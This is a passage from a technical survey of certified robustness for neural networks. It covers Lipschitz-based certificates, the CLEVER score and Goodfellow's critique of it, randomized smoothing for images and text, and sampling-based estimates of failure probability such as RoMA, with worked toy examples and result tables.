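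Computing the exact constant avoids this, but *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that even approximating it is hard in general. The paper also gives an exact algorithm, which can take very long on large networks. A faster alternative is to bound the constant only within some distance R of the input, where many ReLUs may never switch. The certified radius is then the smaller of m(x)/L and R, since the local constant doesn't apply beyond R. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) proved local bounds for two large image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, that were tighter than the global ones. But *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the numerical bounds for standard pretrained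 networks as "vacuous."

A tighter bound wouldn't help a network whose output really changes fast. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, around one CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07, so its constant must be at least about 146. A network built to have a constant of 1 gets a certified radius of about 0.24 around a CIFAR-10 photograph, even though its margin is only about 0.34.

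### Building networks with a constant of 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, which is then called 1-Lipschitz. To make a useful 1-Lipschitz network, the designer needs layers for which the product of the norms is close to the network's actual Lipschitz constant. Rescaling a finished network isn't enough. Halving the toy network's output brings the product of the norms down to 1, but it also halves the margin at x = 0 to 0.75, so the certified radius is still 0.75.

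Orthogonal matrices are well suited to this because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them. Training can penalise weights for not being orthogonal, which usually gets close but doesn't guarantee the constant. The network can also compute its weights from unrestricted parameters, using a formula whose result always has a norm of at most 1. Finally, the optimiser can move directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

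The activation function also matters. Norm-limited stacks of ReLU layers can't represent the absolute value |x|, which the toy network needs. Replacing its two ReLUs with one unit that computes |x| gives the same margin, 1.5 - |x|, with weights of 1 and -1. The product of the norms is now 1, which is small enough to certify the full radius of 1.5. ReLU can still work in 1-Lipschitz networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output.

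Attention layers are a bigger obstacle because they have no finite Lipschitz constant. The products that make them hard to verify can also change arbitrarily fast. Lipschitz versions of attention exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A constant of 1 is also useful only if the margins are large. A network that gives every label the same score has a constant of 0 and certifies nothing. The network is therefore trained to score the correct label at least √2 × epsilon above every other label, which is the margin needed for a certified radius of epsilon. It can't reach this margin just by scaling up all its scores, as an ordinary network could, because that would break the limit on its constant.

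### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

For years these methods worked poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes. The best deterministic results now come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Its network uses orthogonal matrices, an activation that takes the absolute value of some of its inputs, and simple shifts of the image in place of convolution or attention. The table compares it with LiResNet (2023) and BRONet, which *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced. The certified accuracies are for an L2 radius of 36/255.

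| Network | Parameters | Extra generated images | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) still use the 35.0% figure as their deterministic comparison in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. LipNeXt's lead over BRONet at this radius is small if BRONet is trained on the extra images, and LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many parameters. The improvement is clearer at an L2 radius of 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, against 14.2% for LiResNet, though LipNeXt's standard accuracy drops to 41.0%.

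These radii are small. An L2 limit of 36/255, about 0.141, lets a single colour value change by 36 steps. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, each can move by less than a tenth of a step. On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of ordinary photographs correctly and certifies 81.7% at the same radius, with the help of generated training images. The certified accuracy of 35.49% in the previous section is much lower, but it was for an L-infinity limit of 8/255, which lets every value change by 8/255 at once. An L2 limit of 36/255 lets every value in a CIFAR-10 image change by only about 0.65/255 at once.

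A Lipschitz certificate is valid only if L is not an underestimate. The power method, a common way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues point out that stopping it early gives too small a constant, and therefore too large a radius. CLEVER, a score for ordinary networks, has a greater risk of the same error because it estimates the constant from random samples.

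### How CLEVER estimates the constant

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted a robustness number for large networks that did not depend on any particular attack. Their score, CLEVER ("Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness"), still divides the margin by the constant, but without a proof that the constant is large enough.

It uses the fact that the Lipschitz constant of a smooth function on a ball is the largest norm of its gradient there. (A similar result holds for ReLU networks, despite their corners.) For L2 robustness, the norm is the gradient's ordinary length. For L-infinity robustness, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Computing the gradient at one point is easy, but nobody can check every point in a ball with thousands of dimensions. For one input and one alternative label, CLEVER works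 as follows:

1. Let g be the predicted label's score minus the alternative label's score.
2. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius 5 around the input, compute the gradient of g at each, and keep the largest norm.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and use its upper end point as the estimate of L.
5. Divide g at the original input by this estimate. If the result is above 5, report 5, since none of the draws came from further away.

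To cover every possible wrong label, the user repeats the procedure for each one and takes the lowest score.

The reverse Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If the rescaled maxima of larger and larger batches settle into a stable distribution, it must belong to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper end, as the gradient norms must if L is finite. The fitted end point can lie above every sampled norm, so it should be a better estimate of L than the largest of them. For nearly all their images, a statistical test found no significant mismatch between the maxima and the fitted distribution. But the test only covers the draws, so it can't detect a steep region too small for any draw to hit.

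In the toy network, the slope has size 1 at every point except the corner at 0. All the draws therefore give a constant of 1, and the score at x = 0 is 1.5, which is correct.

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distances at which attacks succeeded. The table gives their L2 results for three ImageNet networks, with 100 test images per network. For each image, they chose a wrong label at random and used a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner to try to make the network predict it. They skipped images that the network already misclassified.

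| Network | Average CLEVER score | Average attack distance | Images with score above attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |

The averages look reasonable, since an estimated lower bound should be below the distance an attack achieves. The last column is more worrying because it shows how often the attack reached the wrong label at a distance below the score, which means the score was not a lower bound for that image. This happened for almost a quarter of the Inception-v3 images, and for 25% when the target was the least likely label. Weng and colleagues note that the differences in these cases were fairly small. In the L-infinity comparisons, the score never exceeded the attack distance, but an attack's failure to find a closer example doesn't prove that a score is valid.

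*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER's estimates of the constant with those of a mathematically guaranteed method. CLEVER's estimates were about 1% lower on average, and a constant that is too low makes the radius too high. There were also some outliers, such as in the training of one network with 3,000 units, where CLEVER estimated the constant at about 127 at one point and below 4 at every other. The guaranteed method showed that the 127 was wrong. That error would have made the network look much less robust than it was, and CLEVER's output alone would not have revealed it.

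### Goodfellow's staircase and the reply

Goodfellow argued in April 2018 that gradient masking could make CLEVER's scores far too high. His counterexample is the model from the first section, which rounds each input value up to the next multiple of 1/255 before passing the input to a fragile network. A random draw almost certainly lands between these multiples, where the gradient is zero.

On the toy network, this produces the maximum score of 5 because the estimated constant is zero. But the label changes just above x = 382/255 (about 1.498), so the score is more than three times the robust radius.

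CLEVER's theory requires a finite Lipschitz constant, and a function with jumps doesn't have one. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The ramps can be as narrow as we like. If they take up one billionth of the input range, there is about a 99.95% chance that all 512,000 draws will miss them and the score will still be 5. The true constant is about a billion. Dividing the margin by it would give a valid radius, but one too small to be useful.

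He also objected that the theory never strictly applies on a computer, because rounding to a finite number of bits turns every non-constant function into a series of small jumps. More practically, some units can saturate until their gradients round to zero, and the CLEVER score doesn't indicate when this happens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that October in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They said that CLEVER was for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can run the staircase as usual but compute gradients as if it passed its input through unchanged. This substitution was already a standard way to attack networks with masked gradients. They also said that CLEVER avoids one kind of saturation by using the raw scores, before the network converts them to probabilities.

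Weng and colleagues tried the substitution on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images. For the label that came second, the average score was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 when they reduced each colour to 3 bits, and 0.115 when they compressed the images as JPEGs. The masking layers no longer raised the scores, so the team concluded that the substitution had remedied Goodfellow's concerns.

Weng and colleagues had remedied part of the problems. The substitution works on the toy staircase too, where it brings the score back to 1.5, only slightly above the true radius of 1.498. But Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the staircase can remove it, and was concerned about users who don't know. If training happens to produce narrow, steep regions across many layers, there is no separate staircase to remove, and the gradients that CLEVER computes will look normal. Weng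 and colleagues also associated his objection with attackers who estimate gradients from small differences in the output, but the staircase argument doesn't depend on such estimates, because the staircase's exact gradient is also zero almost everywhere.

Goodfellow's example is artificial. It proves that no fixed number of random gradients can guarantee a lower bound for every Lipschitz function, but it doesn't show how often CLEVER is badly wrong on ordinary networks. The Inception-v3 results are better evidence of that, and they suggest that CLEVER's errors are frequent for some networks but mostly modest.

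### A certified radius and a score of the same size

If LipNeXt certifies a photograph at 36/255 and the computation is correct, no change with an L2 size of up to 0.141 can alter the predicted label. DenseNet's average CLEVER score of 0.142 is nearly the same L2 distance, but it doesn't rule out a closer adversarial example for any of the images. An adversarial example inside LipNeXt's certified radius would expose an error in the proof or the program, while one inside an image's CLEVER score would only mean that the estimate was too high for that image, as it was for many of the Inception-v3 images.

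The score has the advantage of working on networks that people already use. MobileNet classifies 70.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 57.0% for the most accurate LipNeXt. CLEVER can help a designer compare versions of such a network or find inputs to examine more closely. However, anyone who combines it with other measurements in a trust rating shouldn't treat it as a guaranteed distance.

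Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report estimates and proofs separately. Their detector uses an estimated local constant to reject inputs that someone may have altered. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, it rejected every successful adversarial example they tested within the stated limit. They count a rejection as certified only if the estimate was at least as large as the proof requires, which was true for 62% to 82% of the examples.

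## Randomized smoothing: certificates from noisy copies of the input

Randomized smoothing certifies predictions of large networks without access to their weights. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and counts how often each label comes up. This works for any architecture, even for a model available only through an online interface. However, the certificate applies to the classifier that returns the most likely label under noise, not to the network itself.

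That other classifier, the smoothed classifier, works as follows. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation sigma to every input value, independently, and run the original network (the base classifier) on the result. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give. Call the probability of that label p. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above 1/2, the smoothed prediction is constant within an L2 distance of

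R = sigma × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 2. Earlier proofs, one of which used inequalities from differential privacy, gave smaller radii for the same noise.

The toy network returns A when x is between -1.5 and 1.5. With sigma = 0.5 and x = 0, it returns A unless the noise exceeds three standard deviations. So p is about 0.9973, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.78, and the radius is about 1.39.

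### Why the radius has this form

Suppose we know p at x but nothing else about the base classifier, and we want to know how far the vote for A could fall if the input moves by a distance d. The worst case is a base classifier whose A-labeled points have total probability p under noise around x but the lowest possible probability under noise around the new input.

The opponent does best by giving label B to the points that gain the most probability from the move. For Gaussian noise, these are the points furthest in the direction of the move. The worst base classifier therefore divides the space into two half-spaces with a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, with A on the near side and B on the far side.

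For A to have probability p at x, this boundary must be at a distance of sigma × Φ⁻¹(p). If x moves a distance d towards it, A keeps more than half the vote as long as d is less than sigma × Φ⁻¹(p), which is the formula for R. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the half-space classifier has the same p and changes its smoothed label just beyond R.

The formula certifies only 1.39 because its guarantee must hold even in the worst case, where all the noise that produces B lies on one side. In the toy network, that noise is split equally between the two sides, so the smoothed version keeps the label A up to almost exactly 1.5.

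Cohen and colleagues note that the result also follows from a Lipschitz bound. If p(x) is the probability of A at x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/sigma per unit of distance for any base classifier. In the toy example, this quantity serves as the margin, with a value of 2.78 and a Lipschitz constant of 2. Smoothing gives any network a known Lipschitz constant, whereas LipNeXt needed a special architecture to get one.

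With more than two labels, the full formula is R = (sigma/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) - Φ⁻¹(pB)), where pB is the probability of the second most likely label. Most programs set pB to 1 - pA, which gives the shorter formula but can make the radius much smaller. If the top label gets 60% of the votes and the next gets 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 at sigma = 0.5, and the short one gives 0.13.

### From votes to a certificate

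For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it with the following procedure, usually with alpha = 0.001:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and choose the most common label.
2. Run it on another 100,000 noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 1 - alpha.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the label and the radius sigma × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

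The second set of draws must be new because a label that wins a small vote may have won partly by luck. Reusing those votes to estimate p would make it look too high.

The bound in step 3 is the Clopper-Pearson bound, from 1934. It is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability alpha. If all n draws give the same label, then pⁿ = alpha, so the bound is alpha^(1/n). The number of draws therefore limits the certified radius, even for a classifier that always gives the same label and so has an infinite true radius.

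| Draws, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Certified radius at sigma = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

For the toy network at x = 0, about 270 of 100,000 draws would give B, and the certified radius would be about 1.36. With 1,000 draws, three of which gave B, the radius would be about 1.11.

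Raising sigma increases every radius in the table proportionally, but the added noise also obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images correctly at a radius of 0.5 with sigma = 0.25, and 12% at a radius of 3 with sigma = 1. Accuracy without any perturbation was 67% at the lower sigma and 44% at the higher. Certifying each image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours.

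### What exactly is guaranteed

With probability at least 1 - alpha, the procedure either abstains or returns a label that the smoothed classifier gives everywhere within the returned radius. The base classifier can be much less robust. Suppose a flaw makes the toy network return B for every x between 0.200 and 0.201. The network's robust radius at x = 0 drops from 1.5 to 0.2. The flaw is so narrow that it lowers p only from 0.9973 to about 0.9966, and the smoothed classifier still has a certified radius of 1.35. This certificate does not apply to the base network, even if someone deploys that network instead to save time.

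The error probability alpha applies to each certificate separately, so a million certificates at alpha = 0.001 allow up to 1,000 expected errors. There would probably be fewer, because an overestimate of p makes a certificate wrong only if the label really changes inside the reported radius. Setting alpha to one in a billion makes all million certificates correct with probability at least 99.9%. With 100,000 unanimous draws, this lowers the largest possible radius only from 1.91 to 1.77. The guarantee assumes that nobody runs the procedure several times on an input and keeps the largest radius.

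A deployed system can't classify infinitely many noisy copies of each input. For everyday predictions, Cohen and colleagues use far fewer copies than for certification, and the system abstains when the leading label isn't clearly ahead. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention because the certificate only rules out a change to a different label. Just inside the certified radius, the vote may be almost even, so a well-chosen change to the input could make the system abstain most of the time.

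### Noise training, denoisers and current results

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it is of little use if the classifier can't recognise noisy images, and networks normally aren't trained on heavy noise. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training with training on noisy images in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, using ImageNet and sigma = 0.5. At a radius of zero, where a correct label only has to win a proven majority, smoothing certified 0.4% of images with ordinary training and 56.5% with noise training.

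Alternatively, the system can add noise to the image, pass it through a denoiser and give the result to an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, which the theorem allows to be random, so the certificate remains valid. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, make good denoisers. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports results for handwritten digits at sigma = 0.25. At a radius of 0.75, noise training alone certified 69.0% of the digits, and a pretrained diffusion denoiser certified 90.2%. At a radius of 1.0, every method listed for this setting scored zero, because even 100,000 unanimous draws can only certify a radius of 0.95 at this noise level.

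*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that extra denoising steps add randomness and reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Taking five votes instead of one lowered that accuracy further but raised certified accuracy, because it made the correct label more dominant on easy images.

Zargarbashi and colleagues report ImageNet results for sigma = 0.5 and alpha = 0.001. The ResNet-50 was trained on noisy images and used 2,000 noise samples per image. The transformer had a diffusion denoiser in front of it and used 10,000 samples per image. The "certified" columns include certificates for wrong labels as well as correct ones.

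| L2 radius | ResNet-50: certified | ResNet-50: certified accuracy | Transformer: certified | Transformer: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.79% | 60.00% | 91.81% | 59.42% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 53.61% | 78.96% | 55.23% |
| 0.5 | 54.65% | 47.62% | 68.44% | 51.60% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | 41.12% | 59.77% | 48.19% |

At a radius of 0.14, the ResNet-50 certified 70.06% of images and had a certified accuracy of 56.08%. LipNeXt, the best deterministic network, has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at about the same radius. Smoothing already had a clear lead at larger radii. At a radius of 1, the 2019 classifiers reached 37%, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. However, LipNeXt needs only one run of the network, and its certificates have no sampling error.

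The denoiser helps most at large radii, but it also leads to many stable wrong predictions. At a radius of zero, almost a third of all images received a certificate for an incorrect label. One plausible reason is that the denoiser fills in lost detail incorrectly, which gives the classifier a clean image of the wrong object.

### Faster estimates in 2026

Some methods save time by checking the votes as they come in and stopping once the result is clear enough. A statistical correction for the repeated checks keeps the guarantee for each input intact. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, one such method took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5, with a certified accuracy of 45.6% instead of 45.4% at a radius of 0.5.

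Other methods predict the votes instead of counting them. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote from the clean image in one run, then subtract a safety allowance set using images with known votes. On four image collections, certified accuracy at a radius of zero was within 0.84 percentage points of that from 10,000 draws. The preparation takes so much computation that the method saves computation overall only after about 50,000 to 100,000 images. The guarantee is also weaker, because it holds on average over inputs and the main tests allowed an error probability of 25%. The guarantee of a proxy certificate by Zargarbashi and colleagues also holds on average over inputs.

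Lin and colleagues' method reduces the time to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a very small computer, it reduces the time for a CIFAR-10 image from 690.9 seconds to 1.4. The method treats most of the network as linear near the input and estimates how the noise would spread the scores. It then approximates the resulting label probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities that add up to 1. Finally, it draws 100,000 values from that distribution, which takes very little time, and uses them to compute the usual Clopper-Pearson bound.

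That bound covers the randomness of these draws but not the error of the approximation. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet step becomes accurate when the spread of the scores is small, but the certificate doesn't account for the error when it isn't. Their results suggest that this error can be very large. At sigma = 0.5, a radius of 1 requires the correct label to get at least 97.7% of the votes. For CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, counting actual votes confirmed this share for 0.0% of test images, while the new method reported it for 75.2%. These figures can't both be right for the same smoothed classifier, and the vote counts are the better evidence. Lin and colleagues present the radii as certificates, but the radii are estimates, like CLEVER scores.

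### The dimension problem

Gaussian smoothing naturally certifies an L2 ball, but much of the field uses L-infinity limits. If each of the d input values changes by epsilon, the L2 distance is epsilon × √d, so an L2 radius guarantees an L-infinity radius √d times smaller. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. An L2 radius of 1, which is large by the standards of the table above, therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of only about 0.66/255, less than one intensity step in an 8-bit image.

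Certifying the usual limit of 8/255 would require an L2 radius of about 12.2. Even 100,000 unanimous draws certify a radius of only 3.8 × sigma, so sigma would have to be about 3.2. Noise at that level, more than three times the range from black to white, would make the picture unrecognisable.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that independent, identically distributed noise on each value can't avoid the factor of √d for L-infinity, where Cohen and colleagues had suspected that some other kind of noise might work better. Their proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the input values. Random noise moves this sum by only about sigma × √d, while an attacker who raises every value by epsilon moves it by epsilon × d, as in the weighted-sum argument by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. An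 epsilon of around sigma/√d is therefore enough to change the label, and no certificate that relies only on the vote can rule out that the base classifier is of this kind.

For p = 0.99, sigma = 0.5 and a 224-by-224 image, their bound means that no noise of this kind can certify a radius larger than about 2.3/255. Gaussian noise certifies 0.76/255, so a better choice could at most triple the radius. Uniform noise over a box does much worse in high dimensions because its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/d. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for any smoothing method that uses only the probability of the top label.

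These results limit what anyone can prove from the vote. They don't show that smoothed image classifiers are fragile at 8/255, because a trained network is unlikely to behave like the classifier in the proof.

Cohen and colleagues had argued that larger images tolerate more noise. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four, so sigma and the L2 radius can both be four times as large. This argument is fair for L2, but √d is also four times as large, so the L-infinity radius does not change.

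Another approach is to smooth in fewer dimensions. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes methods that first reduce the dimension of the input, and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proposes smoothing two smaller parts of the image separately. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) proves that varying sigma from input to input never gives a larger radius than a constant sigma, for the same p and the same sigma at the input.

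The most direct way around the limits is to learn more than p. In the toy example, suppose we also know that the vote share has zero slope at x = 0. The opponent can then no longer put all the B points on one side, so the worst case becomes the toy network itself, and the certified radius rises from 1.39 to 1.50. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses how much extra information can help in general. Collecting this information takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* mentions one algorithm that uses many such measurements and is 100 times slower than ordinary smoothing.

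### Smoothing text by deleting words

Adding Gaussian noise to a word makes no sense, so text needs another kind of noise and another measure of distance. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a smoothing method for this distance that randomly deletes parts of a sequence, and first applied it to malware detection. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to text classification with any number of labels.

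The method deletes each word with probability q, classifies what is left, and takes a vote over many such deletions. Suppose an attacker replaces r words. The noise deletes all of them with probability q^r, and the base classifier then gets the same input it would have gotten without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the top label's share of the vote by at most 1 - q^r and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The label can't change if the top label's lead is greater than 2 × (1 - q^r). Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius holds when the attacker can also insert and delete words.

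Even with a unanimous vote, a radius of r edits can be certified only if q^r is above 1/2, so the largest possible radius is 3 edits at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%. The table shows results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with 4,000 draws for each radius and 95% confidence.

| Texts | Average length in words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median certified edits |
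|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

A filter can still classify nearly 98% of messages correctly with nine in ten words deleted. For spam and unreliable news, the median radius is the maximum possible at that deletion rate. Performance drops most on film reviews, probably because an opinion can depend on a single word such as "not." A large edit radius isn't always desirable, because inserting one "not" can reverse the correct answer.

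Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and still be classified correctly. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. This required a new proof, because an attacker who changes the length also changes the rate. Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only four or five more edits, because each additional edit in the CERT-ED results multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly a million to ten million.

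*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models by masking some words and replacing them with others of similar meaning. This keeps the noisy texts readable, whereas deleting words leaves fragments. But certificates for word substitutions generally don't cover insertions, so the guarantee doesn't hold if an attacker adds even one word.

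## Measuring one prediction under random changes and model error

Randomized smoothing samples random changes to an input to prove a claim about every change within a radius. The share of samples that alter the label can also be useful in itself. A prediction's local failure probability is the probability that a random change, drawn from a stated distribution around the input, alters the label. Unlike a smoothing certificate, it describes the deployed network, but it gives no guarantee about any particular change.

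At x = 0, the toy network has a robust radius of 1.5. If random changes are spread evenly between -2 and 2, an interval of length 4, the changes that produce B cover a total length of 1, so the failure probability is 0.25. If the range is narrowed to between -1.4 and 1.4, the failure probability is zero. A failure probability therefore means little unless the distribution of changes is also given.

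A prediction with many input values can have a tiny failure probability under random changes and still be easy to attack. Suppose a classifier of small colour photographs changes its label when the changes to the 3,072 input values add up to more than 320 × epsilon. If each change is drawn independently and uniformly between -epsilon and epsilon, their sum has a standard deviation of 32 × epsilon. A failure requires a sum more than ten standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability below 10^-23, so no feasible number of draws would find one. But an attacker who follows the gradient can change the label by raising every value by just over a tenth of epsilon. If epsilon is 8/255, raising every value by 1/255 is enough.

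The failure probability is thus a reasonable measure of robustness to sensor noise or a scratched lens, but a poor one when an attacker chooses the change. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) accept this limit for their estimator, treating failures as random events, as aviation engineers do, and making no claim about attacks.

### Counting failures and simulating rare ones

The simplest estimator draws n random changes and counts the failures. The Clopper-Pearson method, which smoothing uses for a lower bound on the vote, also gives an upper bound on the failure probability. If 250 of 1,000 draws change the toy network's label, the failure probability is at most about 0.27 with 95% confidence. If none of n draws changes the label, the bound is about 3/n, so 1,000 draws without a failure show only that the probability is below about 0.3%.

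That is far from the standards of safety engineering. Levy and Perl model their approach on the aviation rule that a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 per hour. A failure rate per hour isn't the same as a failure rate per random change, but establishing a bound of 10^-9 per change would take three billion draws without a failure for a single input.

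Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that no finite number of draws can verify a limit on the failure probability. Any practical guarantee therefore needs a second probability, the chance that the limit is wrong, which they find confusing. Having two probabilities is awkward to explain, but the second is easy to make small. Going from 95% confidence to a one-in-a-billion chance of error takes only about seven times as many draws. Their other objection, that somebody has to choose and justify the tolerable failure rate, is harder to answer.

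Rare-event simulation gets to smaller probabilities by approaching the failures in stages. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019) adapted one such technique, multilevel splitting, to neural networks. In a simple version, the program draws 1,000 changes and keeps the 500 with the smallest margins. It copies these and moves the copies at random, using moves that preserve the original distribution and rejecting any that raise the margin above the largest of the 500. Then it keeps the lower half again. Each stage halves the remaining probability, so if the margins reach zero after 30 stages, the estimate is about 2^-30, or one in a billion. This might take tens or hundreds of thousands of runs of the network instead of three billion.

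Splitting relies on the margin shrinking as the draws get closer to a failure. Suppose again that a flaw makes the toy network return B for x between 0.200 and 0.201, and that the changes to x = 0 are uniform between -1 and 1. The true failure probability is 0.0005. Splitting would push the draws towards -1 and 1, where the ordinary margin is smallest, and would probably indicate that failures hardly ever happen. A thousand plain draws would also miss the flaw about 61% of the time, but their upper bound of 0.3% on the failure probability would still be correct.

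Another approach, importance sampling, draws from regions where failures are more common and then reweights the results. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) point out in *Towards Robust LLMs* that a few draws with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

### RoMA: fitting a normal curve to the scores

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, proposed a method that needs far fewer draws. Their "Robustness Measurement and Assessment" uses the network's confidences, the positive numbers, adding up to 1, that most classifiers report for their labels. It needs no access to the weights. For one correctly classified input, it works as follows:

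1. Draw a large number of changes uniformly within epsilon, and run the network on each changed input.
2. Record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label.
3. Use the Anderson-Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution.
4. If they don't, apply a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score y with (y^λ - 1)/λ, or with log y if λ is 0. Choose the λ that makes the scores look most normal, and test again.
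5. Compute the mean and standard deviation, and read off from the normal curve the probability that a score exceeds a chosen threshold. If step 4 transformed the scores, transform the threshold too.

The natural threshold is 0.5 when there are two labels. With more labels, the model can predict a wrong one with a confidence of only 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss some failures.

Suppose 1,000 scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 is six standard deviations above the mean, and under a normal distribution the probability of exceeding it is about one in a billion. Counting failures in the same 1,000 draws gives an upper bound of 0.3%, which is three million times higher. The difference comes entirely from assuming that the scores stay normal far beyond the data. The highest of 1,000 normal scores is typically only a little over three standard deviations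 above the mean.

In the toy network, changes spread evenly between -1.4 and 1.4 give margins spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.5, so the margin never reaches zero. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation still gives a failure probability of about 2.4%. This overestimates the risk, and the test in step 3 would catch the error. The test is much less useful against rare flaws. If one change in 10,000 hits a flaw, 1,000 draws will miss it nine times out of ten. The scores from those draws may look perfectly normal, and RoMA could report a failure probability of one in a billion when the true figure is one in 10,000.

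### What the comparison with exact counts can support

Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that keeps dividing the input region until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe volume. They ran it on small synthetic networks and on five of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of 24 hours each.

| Network | Exact failure rate | RoMA's failure rate | Exact Count time | RoMA time |
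|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 5_09 | 10.60% | 9.64% | 2,636 s | 467 s |
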